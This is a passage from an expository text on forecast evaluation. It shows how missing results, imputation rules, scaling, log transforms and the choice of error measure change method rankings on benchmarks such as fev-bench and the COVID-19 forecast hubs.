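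The Poisson and the negative binomial are two standard distributions for sales counts. The Poisson's variance must equal its mean, while the negative binomial allows a larger variance, so it can account for sudden spikes in demand. In a comparison on the 30,490 product series of M5, the negative binomial had both the better mean rank and the better mean scaled score under CRPS. At the 97.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better mean rank on short test periods and the negative binomial had the better mean rank on long ones. At the 99.5th, the Poisson had the better mean rank for every length up to the full 28 days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both percentiles and every length.

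Nobody knows the true distribution of M5 sales. Corani and colleagues treat the negative binomial as the right answer because earlier research supports using it for intermittent demand and because the mean rank moves towards it as the test gets longer. This evidence is reasonable, but weaker than the evidence from the simulation.

They also checked whether the result of averaging scaled scores depends on the divisor, which is a common complaint about the method. They tried the naive forecast's past error, the mean of the past values, and the past score of a simple baseline. For each dataset and test length, all three divisors led to the same choice between the two models. They still advise checking results with at least two divisors. The test covered only two models on intermittent sales, so it doesn't rule out cases like P and Q.

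How much of this applies to a benchmark's final ranking depends on when the benchmark ranks the models. Corani and colleagues extend their warning to fev-bench's win rate, which they describe as the share of series on which a model comes first. But fev-bench counts wins over tasks, after taking the arithmetic mean of the scaled losses over the series and windows in each task. One of its smallest tasks, weekly orders at the retailer Rohlik, has seven series, five windows and a horizon of eight weeks, or 280 forecast values. fev-bench also averages over nine quantile levels from 10 to 90 percent, which leaves out the extreme levels where the skew is worst. The 280 values aren't independent, but this is still far from a test of four values at the 99th percentile.

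The warning applies more strongly to a task like GIFT-Eval's monthly births, whose score combines 24 forecasts of a single series, and to anyone who ranks methods series by series.

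## When some methods have no result on some datasets

The rules described so far need a complete table, with an error for every method on every task. Most real tables have gaps, and benchmark organisers must decide how to treat them before averaging errors or ranking methods.

### Why entries are missing

fev-bench has 2,100 combinations of method and task, and 71 of them have no usable result. Fifteen are failures. The statistical methods account for eleven of these because they exceeded the time limit, one neural network accounts for three, and the foundation model TabPFN-TS for one. The other 56 are results that Shchur and colleagues discard because the developer had trained the model on some of the same data. Half of those belong to a single model, Salesforce's Moirai-2.0.

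Failures depend on the machine as well as the method, so a laboratory with different hardware would have different missing results. Shchur and colleagues ran the statistical methods on 16 processor cores and the foundation models on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They also changed the settings of Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, so that it wouldn't run out of memory on the larger tasks.

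Some missing results don't appear in a count of failures. Neural networks trained separately on each task need enough past data, and some early test windows had too little. Shchur and colleagues used the seasonal naive forecast in those windows, so the neural network's published score includes the baseline's errors.

The gaps are much larger in the COVID-19 forecast hubs, where research teams submitted new forecasts every week but could join late and choose which states to cover. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 79 weeks of forecasts from the United States hub. Four models submitted forecasts at the start, and about 41 did in an average week of 2021. A model that covered all 50 states at all four horizons every week would have made 15,800 state forecasts. The 28 models in the main comparison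 made between 9,660 and 15,460.

Sometimes the data themselves are missing. *LiveHouse-TS* collects new observations from public sources, and seven of its 17 datasets had gaps during collection. It sets those seven aside for every model, which keeps the comparison fair but removes about two fifths of the benchmark.

How much a gap matters depends on its cause. If a program crashes because of a bug that has nothing to do with accuracy, its other results are a reasonable sample of what it can do, but if a team withholds forecasts when its model looks unreliable, the remaining results overstate the model's accuracy. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) describe a scoring package that many epidemiologists use, and they recommend checking which forecasts are available before comparing scores. In their example data, one model has no forecasts of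 cases, and another is missing nine of its 128 forecasts of deaths.

### Averages over different datasets

Suppose a third method, C, joins the four-dataset example but has no result on electricity, perhaps because it ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load (megawatts) | 1000 | 700 | 800 | – |
| Retail sales (items) | 10 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
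| Temperature (degrees) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average of available errors | 253.1 | 178.4 | 202.2 | 3.4 |

Method C has an average error of 3.4 and method B has an average error of 202.2, yet B beats C on every dataset that both forecast. C's average is lower only because it leaves out the dataset with the largest numbers.

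Scaling corrects this particular mistake and puts B ahead again. C's error ratios to the seasonal naive are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with a geometric mean of 0.85, while B's geometric mean over all four datasets is 0.76.

Scaling removes differences in units but doesn't correct for missing results. Suppose that A's developers submit a result only for electricity, the one dataset on which A does well. Its error ratio there is 0.70, so its geometric mean over the submitted results is also 0.70, compared with 0.98 over all four datasets. A now ranks ahead of B.

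Win rates have the same problem. If the seasonal naive, A and B are the only methods, A wins 25 percent of its comparisons when it has results on every dataset. When it has results only on electricity, it wins both of its comparisons, or 100 percent, and B wins 80 percent.

### What the usual remedies do to A and B

Organisers can handle missing results by keeping only the tasks that every method completed, comparing methods two at a time on the tasks each pair shares, or filling the gaps with a substitute score (imputation). The table applies these remedies to A's single entry, with the seasonal naive and B as the other methods. Each figure is an error relative to the seasonal naive, and lower is better.

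| Treatment | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters all four datasets | 0.98 | 0.76 | B |
| Average whatever each method has | 0.70 | 0.76 | A |
| Keep only the shared dataset, electricity | 0.70 | 0.80 | A |
| Compare pairs on shared datasets | 0.69 | 0.77 | A |
| Fill A's gaps with the average of the other methods' errors | 0.83 | 0.76 | B |
| Fill A's gaps with the seasonal naive's error | 0.91 | 0.76 | B |

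If we keep only the shared tasks, we compare A and B on the same data, but A's developers have chosen which task is shared. The rule also discards B's results on the other three datasets. If C were included, no shared task would remain, because A has results only on electricity and C has results on every dataset except electricity.

The share of tasks on which every method has a result shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds methods. If ten methods each miss a random tenth of the tasks, all ten have a result on only about 35 percent of them. With 30 methods, the share is about 4 percent.

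Comparing methods in pairs discards less data, because a missing result for one method affects only the pairs that include it. A still comes out ahead, because electricity is the only dataset on which it can be compared with B or the seasonal naive.

Imputation puts B back in front, but a method gains by failing on datasets where it would lose to the baseline. A scores 0.91, which is better than the 0.98 it would score with results on every dataset. On each of its three missing datasets, A would have had an error ratio of 1.10, and the substitute gives it 1.00. Its win rate also rises from 25 to 44 percent, because it now ties with the seasonal naive on those datasets instead of losing to it.

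Replacing a ratio of $r$ with 1 on one of $R$ tasks lowers the average logarithm of the ratios by $\ln(r)/R$. If a method fails on ten of 100 tasks where its ratio would have been 1.5, replacing those ten ratios with 1 lowers its geometric mean by 4 percent, which is enough to move it up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

A harsher substitute reduces the incentive but may not remove it. Organisers could give A the worst score among the other methods on each dataset. That changes nothing in this example, because the seasonal naive is the worst of the others on all three datasets. A would have done worse than any of them.

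A good argument for filling gaps with the baseline's score is that a company whose forecasting program crashes overnight still needs a forecast in the morning, and the seasonal naive forecast takes very little compute. The filled score then measures the method together with its fallback. If A's developers had said from the start that A was only for electricity, 0.91 would fairly describe the result of running A on electricity and the baseline on everything else. The score would be unfair if they had run A on all four datasets and withheld three of the results after seeing them.

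Organisers can limit that kind of selection by making developers commit before the results exist. The United States hub asked each team with several versions of a model to name in advance the one to score. Forecasts of the future also make it harder to hide bad results, since nobody knows the score when the forecast is due, although a team can still skip a week in which its model looks wrong.

### Relative skill in the COVID-19 forecast hubs

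Missing forecasts were a serious problem for the hubs because some periods were much harder to forecast than others. The weighted interval score is in the units of the data, so it rises when deaths rise. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that every model had high scores around December 2020 and January 2021 and low ones in June 2021. A team that joined in the spring of 2021 could have had a better average score than a more accurate team that had forecast the winter.

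Scores also vary by place. Cramer and colleagues left the territories out of their overall averages because models were often accurate there just by predicting few or no deaths, so covering them would have lowered a model's average error. They also left out the national forecasts, whose scores were large enough to dominate the average. If they had included these forecasts, a model's average would have depended on which places its team happened to cover, much as C's average depends on having skipped electricity.

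To keep the comparisons reasonable, they first required each model to have an eligible submission in at least 47 of 79 weeks. A submission was eligible if it covered at least 25 of 51 locations, all four horizons from one to four weeks, and a full set of quantiles. They acknowledge that these criteria may exclude valuable approaches whose teams covered few places or weeks. They report that the ranking was robust to other thresholds.

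The hubs then compare the remaining models in pairs. Bosse and colleagues describe the calculation, which their package carries out. For two models $i$ and $j$, it takes only the forecasts that both of them made and divides one mean score by the other:

$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\text{mean score of } i \text{ on the shared forecasts}}{\text{mean score of } j \text{ on the shared forecasts}}.$$

A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios with the other models, and dividing it by the baseline's relative skill makes the baseline equal to 1:

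$$\theta_i=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M},\qquad \text{scaled relative skill}=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_b}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $b$ is the baseline, and the product includes each model's ratio with itself, which is 1. Lower values are better, unlike for the skill score in fev-bench.

The calculation works well for method C. On the three datasets that B and C share, C's mean raw error is 1.14 times B's and 0.81 times the seasonal naive's. B's mean raw error over four datasets is 0.80 times the seasonal naive's. The scaled relative skill is 0.77 for B and 0.84 for C, so B is ahead even though the errors are still in their original units and C has no result on electricity.

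If no results are missing, $\theta_{ij}$ is model $i$'s mean score divided by model $j$'s. Dividing by the baseline's result then cancels the other models' scores and leaves the model's mean score relative to the baseline's, so the pairwise method agrees with the simple ratio. When results are missing, the other models' scores don't cancel, so a model's result depends on which other models are included. In the table above, A scores 0.69 instead of 0.70 because its comparison with B on electricity also counts.

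Pairs of models with no shared forecasts drop out of the calculation. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that are at least 50 percent complete, since two models that each cover more than half of the forecasts must share some. In Cramer and colleagues' main comparison, every pair of models shared at least about 4,000 state forecasts.

By this measure the hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, had a relative score of 0.61, or 39 percent less error than the baseline. The individual models UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm followed with 0.63 and 0.64. Cramer and colleagues add a second measure, the standardised rank, which places a forecast among only those models that forecast the same place, week and horizon. It is 1 for the best of them and 0 for the worst:

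$$\text{standardised rank}=1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of models that made the forecast. Third place among 11 models gives 0.80, and third among 41 gives 0.95. This accounts for the number of competitors but not for how good they were.

Epidemiologists still use the pairwise method. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built many ensembles from models in the European hub to see how the number of models affects accuracy. An ensemble existed only on dates when all of its members had submitted, so different ensembles covered different dates, and those covering quiet periods would have had lower scores. They kept only ensembles whose members were jointly available for at least half of the study period, and compared them in pairs on shared dates. In a second analysis, all the ensembles were available on all 52 dates,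 so they divided one average score by another.

Pairwise comparison corrects for tasks that are hard for every model, but it can't correct for tasks that are hard for one model in particular, which is why A stays ahead of B. In the hubs, a model that skipped weeks when it was likely to do worse than its rivals would have had a better relative score than if it had forecast every week.

### Three ways of filling the same gaps

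An analysis of the United States hub shows how much the treatment of missing forecasts can matter, even when few are missing. In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) selected ten models that had each submitted more than 90 percent of the possible state forecasts of deaths over 109 weeks, from November 2020 to November 2022. A model with no missing forecasts had 21,800. They treated missing forecasts in three ways, giving each one the worst score that any model had for the same date, place and horizon, giving it the average score for that combination, or leaving it out.

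The table has six of the ten models, with the average weighted interval score under each treatment. Lower is better.

| Model | Forecasts submitted | Worst score | Average score | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 100% | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Karlen-pypm | 93.6% | 41.2 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 95.1% | 42.8 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 91.7% | 49.8 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
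| Hub baseline | 100% | 52.1 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 94.5% | 52.6 | 49.9 | 50.3 |

BPagano-RtDriven has the same score under all three rules, but it ranks first under the worst-score rule and third under the two milder ones, where Karlen-pypm ranks first. The choice of rule also determines whether UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, at the bottom of the table, is better or worse than the baseline.

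Karlen-pypm is missing only 1,400 forecasts, but they were unusually hard. Its scores under the three rules imply that the average model scored about 71 on those forecasts, compared with about 47 over the whole period. The worst scores averaged about 160. Leaving these forecasts out therefore makes Karlen-pypm look better than it should, and giving it the worst score for each probably makes it look too bad.

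Karlen-pypm was probably ahead. BPagano-RtDriven would deserve first place over all 21,800 forecasts only if Karlen-pypm had averaged more than 145 on the ones it did not make, about twice the average model's score. That is unlikely for a model that did so well elsewhere. Cramer and colleagues' pairwise comparison, which covers an overlapping but earlier period, also has Karlen-pypm ahead, 0.64 to 0.77.

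RobertWalraven-ESG, by contrast, missed easy forecasts, on which the average model scored about 19. Even the worst scores on them averaged about 41, which is better than its own average of 50.6. Filling in the worst scores therefore improves its average, since the worst score is a penalty only relative to other models on the same task. Leaving the missed forecasts out makes it look worse than either kind of imputation does.

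Kim and colleagues use the worst score in their main results because they consider it the most conservative choice. They measure how much each model contributes to an ensemble's accuracy, and Karlen-pypm ranks first on that measure under all three treatments. However, they warn that the choice of treatment can change the rankings, and they call for more work on guidelines. The ten models had far fewer missing results than most, so the effect is probably larger on a table with more missing results.

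### How fev-bench fills its gaps

Shchur and colleagues use a different substitute for each kind of gap. If a model fails on a task, they give it the seasonal naive's score. If its developer reports that it trained on any part of the same dataset at the same sampling frequency, they replace the submitted result with the score of Chronos-Bolt (Base), an older Amazon model. At the time of release, this was the strongest model that had trained on none of the benchmark data and forecast one series at a time. This second rule applies only to pretrained models, since methods that train on each task separately are supposed to use its training data.

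They considered two ways of dropping leaked tasks and rejected both. Dropping a task only for the affected model would leave each model with its own set of tasks, so neither win rates nor skill scores would be comparable. Dropping it for every model would keep the scores comparable, but each submission with a new overlap would permanently remove a task, so the benchmark would shrink as it became more popular.

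Imputation keeps all 100 tasks, and it affects what developers choose to report. Disqualifying a model for any overlap between its training data and the benchmark would give its developers a reason to hide the overlap. Shchur and colleagues want the penalty to be large enough to discourage training on the benchmark but small enough that an honest developer will still disclose any overlap.

That reasoning is sound for a strong model. TimesFM-2.5 has a skill score of 42.2 percent and Chronos-Bolt, the substitute, has 38.9 percent, so TimesFM-2.5 probably loses a little on each of its ten leaked tasks. A model weaker than Chronos-Bolt would gain from reporting overlap. Sundial, for example, has a skill score of 33.4 percent, so the substitute score on its one leaked task is, on average, better than its own would be. The best models will lose more from reporting overlap as they improve, because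 the substitute stays the same.

Moirai-2.0 is given Chronos-Bolt's score on the 28 of 100 tasks where it has no result of its own, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. Their skill scores are 39.3 and 38.9 percent. Their geometric mean errors differ by about 0.7 percent over all 100 tasks, which implies a difference of about 0.9 percent over the 72 tasks where Moirai-2.0 has its own results.

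To test whether the substitutes affected the ranking, Shchur and colleagues removed the ten tasks on which any model other than Moirai-2.0 had reported overlap. They left Moirai-2.0 out of the test because including it would have meant removing too many tasks. The other models they list stayed in the same order by both win rate and skill score.

| Model | Leaked tasks | Skill score, 100 tasks with substitutes | Skill score, 90 tasks |
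|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0 | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| TiRex | 1 | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10 | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0 | 41.5% | 42.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 8 | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| FlowState | 8 | 39.9% | 40.4% |

The check is reassuring, but TimesFM-2.5 comes within 0.1 points of TiRex on the 90 tasks, after trailing by 0.4 on all 100. Dropping the leaked tasks also doesn't test the substitute for failures, because the failures remain in both columns.

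The weakness in A's example appears in real results when a method fails. AutoETS failed on three tasks and received an error ratio of 1 on each. Its skill score is −26.8 percent, so its errors on the other 97 tasks were on average well above the baseline's. Over those 97 tasks alone, its skill score would be about −27.7 percent, so the failures slightly improved its score. A program that crashed on all 100 tasks would have a skill score of zero and would rank above AutoETS by that measure, though not by win rate.

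The same rule penalizes a good method. The statistical ensemble failed on four tasks and has a skill score of 20.7 percent, against about 21.5 percent on the 96 tasks it completed. LightGBM, a machine-learning method that completed every task, has a skill score of 21.0 percent, so the four failures may have moved the ensemble from above LightGBM to below it. On a benchmark where a method fails on a fifth of the tasks, the choice of substitute for the missing results could matter more than the choice between win rate and skill score.

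### Models that join a live benchmark late

A live benchmark scores forecasts of values that nobody has observed yet, which prevents a model from training on the answers. It also guarantees missing entries, because a model that joins in June can't make a fair forecast for May. For each model, LiveHouse-TS leaves out every task issued before that model joined. It records these tasks as not applicable and doesn't count them as failures, so no results need to be imputed for them.

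The developers offer two kinds of ranking to make up for the unequal histories. Daily, weekly and monthly boards compare models over the same recent window. This in effect keeps only shared tasks, and it discards most of the older models' history. The other ranking compares models in pairs, using every task on which both were active.

This pairwise ranking counts wins instead of dividing mean scores as the hubs do. For each pair of models, the developers compare the errors at each release of new data, calculate a win rate that gives every dataset equal weight, and average a model's win rates over its opponents. Without equal weights, the most frequent datasets would supply nearly all of the comparisons, since the datasets range from prices recorded every second to national output recorded once a year. A new model may still wait a long time for its first annual result, so its early ranking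 depends mostly on frequently updated datasets.

A result can also be partly missing, as when a method forecasts a single number for each future value instead of a distribution. LiveHouse-TS uses the absolute error as the CRPS for these methods, while the United States hub required a complete set of quantiles. The LiveHouse-TS rule lets more methods take part but treats their forecasts as certain, so they usually score worse than methods that forecast a distribution.

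### Adjusting for difficulty

Organisers can also estimate how hard each task is and correct every method's score for the tasks it attempted. The simplest version assumes that the logarithm of an error is the sum of a task's difficulty, a method's general level of error, and noise:

$$\ln E_{rj}=t_r+m_j+\text{noise}.$$

A program finds the values of $t_r$ and $m_j$ that best fit the available errors. On a complete table, this ranks the methods in the same order as the geometric mean. When results are missing, the fit uses the other methods' results to estimate whether a method attempted easy or hard tasks. In the four-dataset example with the seasonal naive, B and C, it estimates C's overall error at 0.86 of the seasonal naive's and B's at 0.76. C's figure rises from the 0.85 calculated on its own three datasets because the model predicts a ratio of about 0.88 for C on electricity, where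 B's advantage over the seasonal naive was smaller than on average.

Another version estimates a task's difficulty from its features, so it also works when few other methods attempted the task. Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression for each team's forecasts of COVID-19 cases, with the logarithm of a normalised weighted interval score as the outcome. The regression accounted for the horizon and the number of reported cases, since scores rise with both. They used it to find the phases of the epidemic in which each team did worst, and used pairwise comparisons instead to rank the teams.

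Both versions assume that a task is about equally hard for every method. This fails for A, which does well on electricity and badly on everything else. If A has results only on electricity, the model with one difficulty per task estimates its overall error at 0.68 of the seasonal naive's, which is better than its unadjusted 0.70. B did slightly worse than usual on electricity, so the model estimates that electricity is slightly hard and lowers A's estimated error to adjust for it.

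## The same forecasts scored under different rules

The most direct way to test how a scoring rule affects a ranking is to score the same forecasts under different rules, so that any difference between the rankings comes from the rule. Davydenko and Fildes did this with forecasts from a company's software and its experts, and the choice of mean decided which looked better. Other researchers have rescored larger sets of methods. In some cases the rankings barely changed, and in others a method near the top fell almost to the bottom.

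### How closely the common measures agree

Armstrong and Collopy found that RMSE ranked methods inconsistently across samples. They also checked whether different measures ranked the methods in the same order on the same series.

They compared six measures. RMSE, MAPE and the median percentage error need no baseline. The other three compare each forecast with that of a random walk, which repeats the last value. They are the share of forecasts that beat the random walk, and the geometric mean and median of the ratios between the two errors. The table shows how well the six measures agreed when they ranked 11 methods by their one-year-ahead forecasts.

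| Measures compared | 18 annual series | All 90 annual series |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| RMSE and median ratio | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| RMSE and geometric mean of ratios | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Median percentage error and median ratio | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| MAPE and median percentage error | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Share of wins and geometric mean of ratios | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On 18 series, methods that ranked high by RMSE tended to rank low by the median ratio. The two measures mostly agreed on 90 series, which means that much of the disagreement on 18 series was noise from the small sample. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that the measures assess the same underlying accuracy.

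The exception is the share of wins, whose average correlation with the other five measures on 90 series was only 0.43, compared with 0.80 among those five. Armstrong and Collopy attribute this to the size of the errors, which the share of wins doesn't take into account. Using more series reduces the noise in a ranking, but it doesn't make two measures agree if they score different aspects of the forecasts.

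The evidence against RMSE was strong but not uniform. Armstrong and Collopy averaged the six rankings into a consensus. RMSE's ranking had an average correlation of 0.62 with this consensus, and only 0.17 for forecasts eight quarters ahead, while MAPE, the median percentage error and the two ratio measures all averaged between 0.88 and 0.90. For annual forecasts six years ahead, however, RMSE's rankings were more stable across samples than MAPE's, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.30.

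One of their side tests suggests that squaring was not the main problem with RMSE. Theil's U2 is also a squared-error measure, but it divides a method's root mean squared error on each series by the random walk's, so series with large values can't dominate. It ranked the methods almost exactly as a ratio of total absolute errors did, with correlations of 0.996 on annual data and 0.991 on quarterly data. The rejection of RMSE therefore applies to raw squared errors pooled across series, not to scaled measures such as RMSSE, which came later.

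Armstrong and Collopy recommended choosing among methods by the median ratio when there are few series and by the median percentage error when there are many. They tested only methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, using one cut-off per series and only economic and demographic data with a meaningful zero.

The choice of measure mattered even less in a later, larger comparison. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), from the National Technical University of Athens, compares the average ranks of methods that forecast single numbers and reports only small discrepancies between measures. The discrepancies are smallest within a family, such as among percentage measures or among scaled ones.

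This is the main evidence that the choice of measure matters little, and it fits what Armstrong and Collopy saw on their full set of series. Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. Dividing by a constant can't change the order of methods on a single series, so MAE, MASE and the ratio to a baseline's MAE must agree exactly when methods are ranked within each series and the ranks are averaged. Percentage errors can rank the methods differently because the divisor changes at every step, so the small discrepancies between families of measures are more informative than the agreement.

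The study's finding is about the choice of error measure, not later choices such as how to average over series, how to weight each dataset and how to handle missing entries.

### Three rankings of a student competition

Two nearly identical rankings can have different winners. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course in Karlsruhe in which students made real forecasts every Wednesday in the winter of 2021–22. They forecast the return on Germany's DAX stock index, and the temperature and wind speed at a Berlin weather station, each at five horizons. Each forecast consisted of five quantiles, which the organisers scored with the quantile loss.

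The organisers ranked 21 forecasters in three ways. For the official ranking, they averaged each forecaster's ranks across the 15 combinations of target and horizon. For the second, they added up skill scores relative to a simple benchmark. For the third, they added up the raw scores, even though these were in percent, degrees and kilometres per hour.

Every pair of rankings had a correlation of at least 98.4 percent. The runner-up in the official ranking was also second by skill scores but first by raw scores.

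Raw scores worked well here partly by luck, because no target had a much larger scale than the others. The benchmark's 95 percent intervals were about 5 to 11 wide for the stock index, 3 to 5 for temperature and 7 to 11 for wind. If the organisers had measured the index in points, a 1 percent return at a level of about 15,000 would have been 150 points, and the index would have dominated the sum.

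Bracher and colleagues also tested how much the official ranking depended on which weeks were scored. They resampled the forecast weeks with replacement 10,000 times and ranked the forecasters each time. The official winner came first in 48.5 percent of the samples and the runner-up in 31.8 percent, while ten of the 21 forecasters never came first. The change of rule therefore swapped two forecasters who were barely distinguishable on 14 weeks of data. The other forecasters differed enough in skill that all three rules ranked them in roughly the same order.

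### Scoring after taking logarithms

Epidemiologists disagree about whether large outbreaks should dominate a forecaster's score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, worked out what happens when they don't. They take the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the actual value, and then apply the usual score. For a single-number forecast, the error becomes

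$$|\ln \hat y-\ln y|=\left|\ln\frac{\hat y}{y}\right|\approx\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y}\quad\text{when } \hat y \text{ is close to } y.$$

If there are 100 cases and the forecast is 110, the log error is 0.095, close to the percentage error of 10 percent. The two differ more for larger misses. Forecasts of 50 and 200 are both wrong by a factor of two and have a log error of 0.69, but their percentage errors are 50 and 100 percent. The log error is closest to the symmetric percentage error, which is 0.67 for both forecasts as a fraction.

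Logarithms also suit the way epidemics grow. If cases start at $y_0$ and grow at an average rate $r$ for $t$ weeks, they reach $y_0e^{rt}$. A forecast that assumes the rate $\hat r$ has a log error of $t\,|\hat r-r|$, so the score measures how well the forecaster judged the growth rate.

Suppose an area has 1,000 cases a week and the true growth rate is 0.3 a week, which gives 1,822 cases after two weeks. One forecaster assumes a rate of 0.5 and forecasts 2,718, and another assumes 0.1 and forecasts 1,221. Both rates are off by 0.2, so both forecasts have a log error of 0.4. Their raw errors are 896 and 601 cases, so raw scoring penalises the high forecast about 50% more.

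Taking logs also changes the weight of each place. In the hub data that Bosse and colleagues analysed, raw scores for cases two weeks ahead grew roughly with the size of the forecast to the power 0.88, so a place that expected ten times as many cases had a score about 7.5 times as high. The log transformation almost removed this relationship, and small places then had slightly higher scores than large ones.

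Because zero has no logarithm, Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every forecast and every actual value before taking logs. The choice of constant matters when counts are low. If a place has no deaths and the forecast is 3, the log error is ln 4, or 1.39, the same as for a forecast of 4,003 when 1,000 people die. If the constant were 10, the first error would fall to 0.26 and the second would hardly change. In Bosse and colleagues' data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest places the largest weight, and a very large constant gave weights close to those of raw scores.

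They tested the effect on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub made between March 2021 and December 2022. They kept the seven models that had forecast cases and deaths in 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead, on at least 46 dates. To allow for missing forecasts, they used the same pairwise comparison as the United States hub.

For any single forecast, the models ranked in mostly the same order with or without logs. Their order changed considerably once the scores were averaged over places and dates, and it changed more at longer horizons. The difference therefore came mainly from how much each place and date counted in the average.

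For cases, results changed most for the ILM-EKF model, which did better on the log scale, and the hub's baseline, which did worse. ILM-EKF had often forecast too many cases, and taking logs reduces the penalty for that. The baseline often gave some probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast very wide on a log scale. The hub's ensemble ranked first for both cases and deaths under both rules.

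The two rules also weight errors differently at different stages of an epidemic. On raw counts, forecasts that keep rising after a peak score worst. Taking logs increases the penalty for missing the start of a new wave, even though counts are still low. A hospital planner worried about the peak and an official watching for the next wave could reasonably choose different rules.

Bosse and colleagues cleaned the data more than evaluators ordinarily would. They dropped about 13 percent of the actual values as anomalies. They also dropped under 0.2 percent of each model's forecasts because these were so wrong that they distorted the averages, though they say that evaluators should normally keep such forecasts. With only seven models, the study gives little evidence of how often taking logs would change a larger ranking.

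The order of the steps also matters. Scoring the raw forecasts and then taking logs of the scores rewards overconfidence. In a simulation with a true spread of 1.0, a forecast with a spread of 0.9 had the best average of logged scores. Averaging the logs of individual scores ranks forecasts in the same order as their geometric mean, so this agrees with the simulation by Corani and colleagues in which geometric means favoured a distribution that was too narrow.

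### Several winners from one table

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on data from their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work. The data are the monthly value of completed work for each customer from January 2021 to July 2026. The company's production method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. The test included the 1,887 of 5,779 customers with enough history. Each method forecast six months ahead from up to eight cut-offs, giving 11,516 cases, each of which is one customer at one cut-off.

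The table shows the production method and five of the strongest competitors. DeepAR and N-HiTS are neural networks trained on all customers together, TimesFM 2.5 and FlowState are foundation models, and IMAPA is a method for intermittent demand. The last column gives the share of cases in which a method had a lower RMSSE than the production method. The best figure in each column is in bold.

| Method | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE | Mean MASE | Mean rank | Beats production method |
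|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | **0.806** | 0.523 | 0.932 | 10.44 | 75.0% |
| N-HiTS | 0.809 | 0.536 | 0.929 | 10.64 | 74.1% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | **0.519** | **0.926** | 10.43 | 75.5% |
| IMAPA | 0.838 | 0.557 | 0.975 | **10.33** | 75.3% |
| FlowState | 0.842 | 0.553 | 0.950 | 10.98 | **76.1%** |
| Production method | 1.090 | 0.794 | 1.216 | 16.84 | – |

The five columns have four different winners, but none of the five methods is clearly better than the others. Islam and Mohammed calculate that two mean ranks must differ by at least 0.37 to count as different, and IMAPA leads DeepAR, N-HiTS and TimesFM by less than that. The threshold is probably too low, because it treats several cases from the same customer as independent. With one random cut-off per customer, it rises to 0.92, and FlowState is then also indistinguishable from IMAPA. The production method does badly on each of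 the first four statistics, ranking 22nd or 23rd out of 25.

DeepAR's first place also depends on the cases missing from its average. DeepAR and N-HiTS need more history than some customers have, so they were scored on only 10,341 of the 11,516 cases. DeepAR would keep its lead over TimesFM on mean RMSSE if it averaged less than about 1.05 on the other 1,175 cases. An average of 1.05 would be 30 percent worse than its average on the cases it was scored on. That is possible for customers with short histories, but it would be a large increase in error.

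The choice of measure can even change which method looks better and whether the difference is significant. LightGBM has a mean RMSSE of 0.908 and beats the production method in 65 percent of cases. But when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors from all forecast steps and tested the difference, the production method came out significantly better.

Islam and Mohammed also scored prediction intervals, which they built with the same procedure for every method, using that method's own past errors. The ranking by interval quality had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by forecast error, and the method with the best forecasts ranked 11th for intervals. For customers with intermittent demand, the correlation was 0.02. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 25 methods. On public retail data, with seven simpler methods, the correlation was 0.89, and they could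 not explain the difference.

fev-bench has a similar case, although its best model is the same under every rule. In November 2026, Choudhry and colleagues published results for four foundation models on its 100 tasks, without covariates. The table gives each model's mean score across tasks, where lower is better, and its skill score, where higher is better.

| Model | Mean MASE | MASE skill score | Mean scaled quantile loss | Quantile skill score |
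|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST-FM-R1 | 1.585 | 32.8% | 1.315 | 44.6% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.619 | 30.5% | 1.365 | 42.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.633 | 31.2% | 1.342 | 43.8% |
| Toto-2-313M | 1.665 | 31.6% | 1.388 | 43.3% |

The three models behind PatchTST-FM-R1 rank in the order TiRex-2, Chronos-2, Toto-2 by mean MASE and in the reverse order by skill score. Toto-2's geometric mean error is 1.6 percent lower than TiRex-2's, but its arithmetic mean is 2.8 percent higher. The same two models also swap places under the scaled quantile loss.

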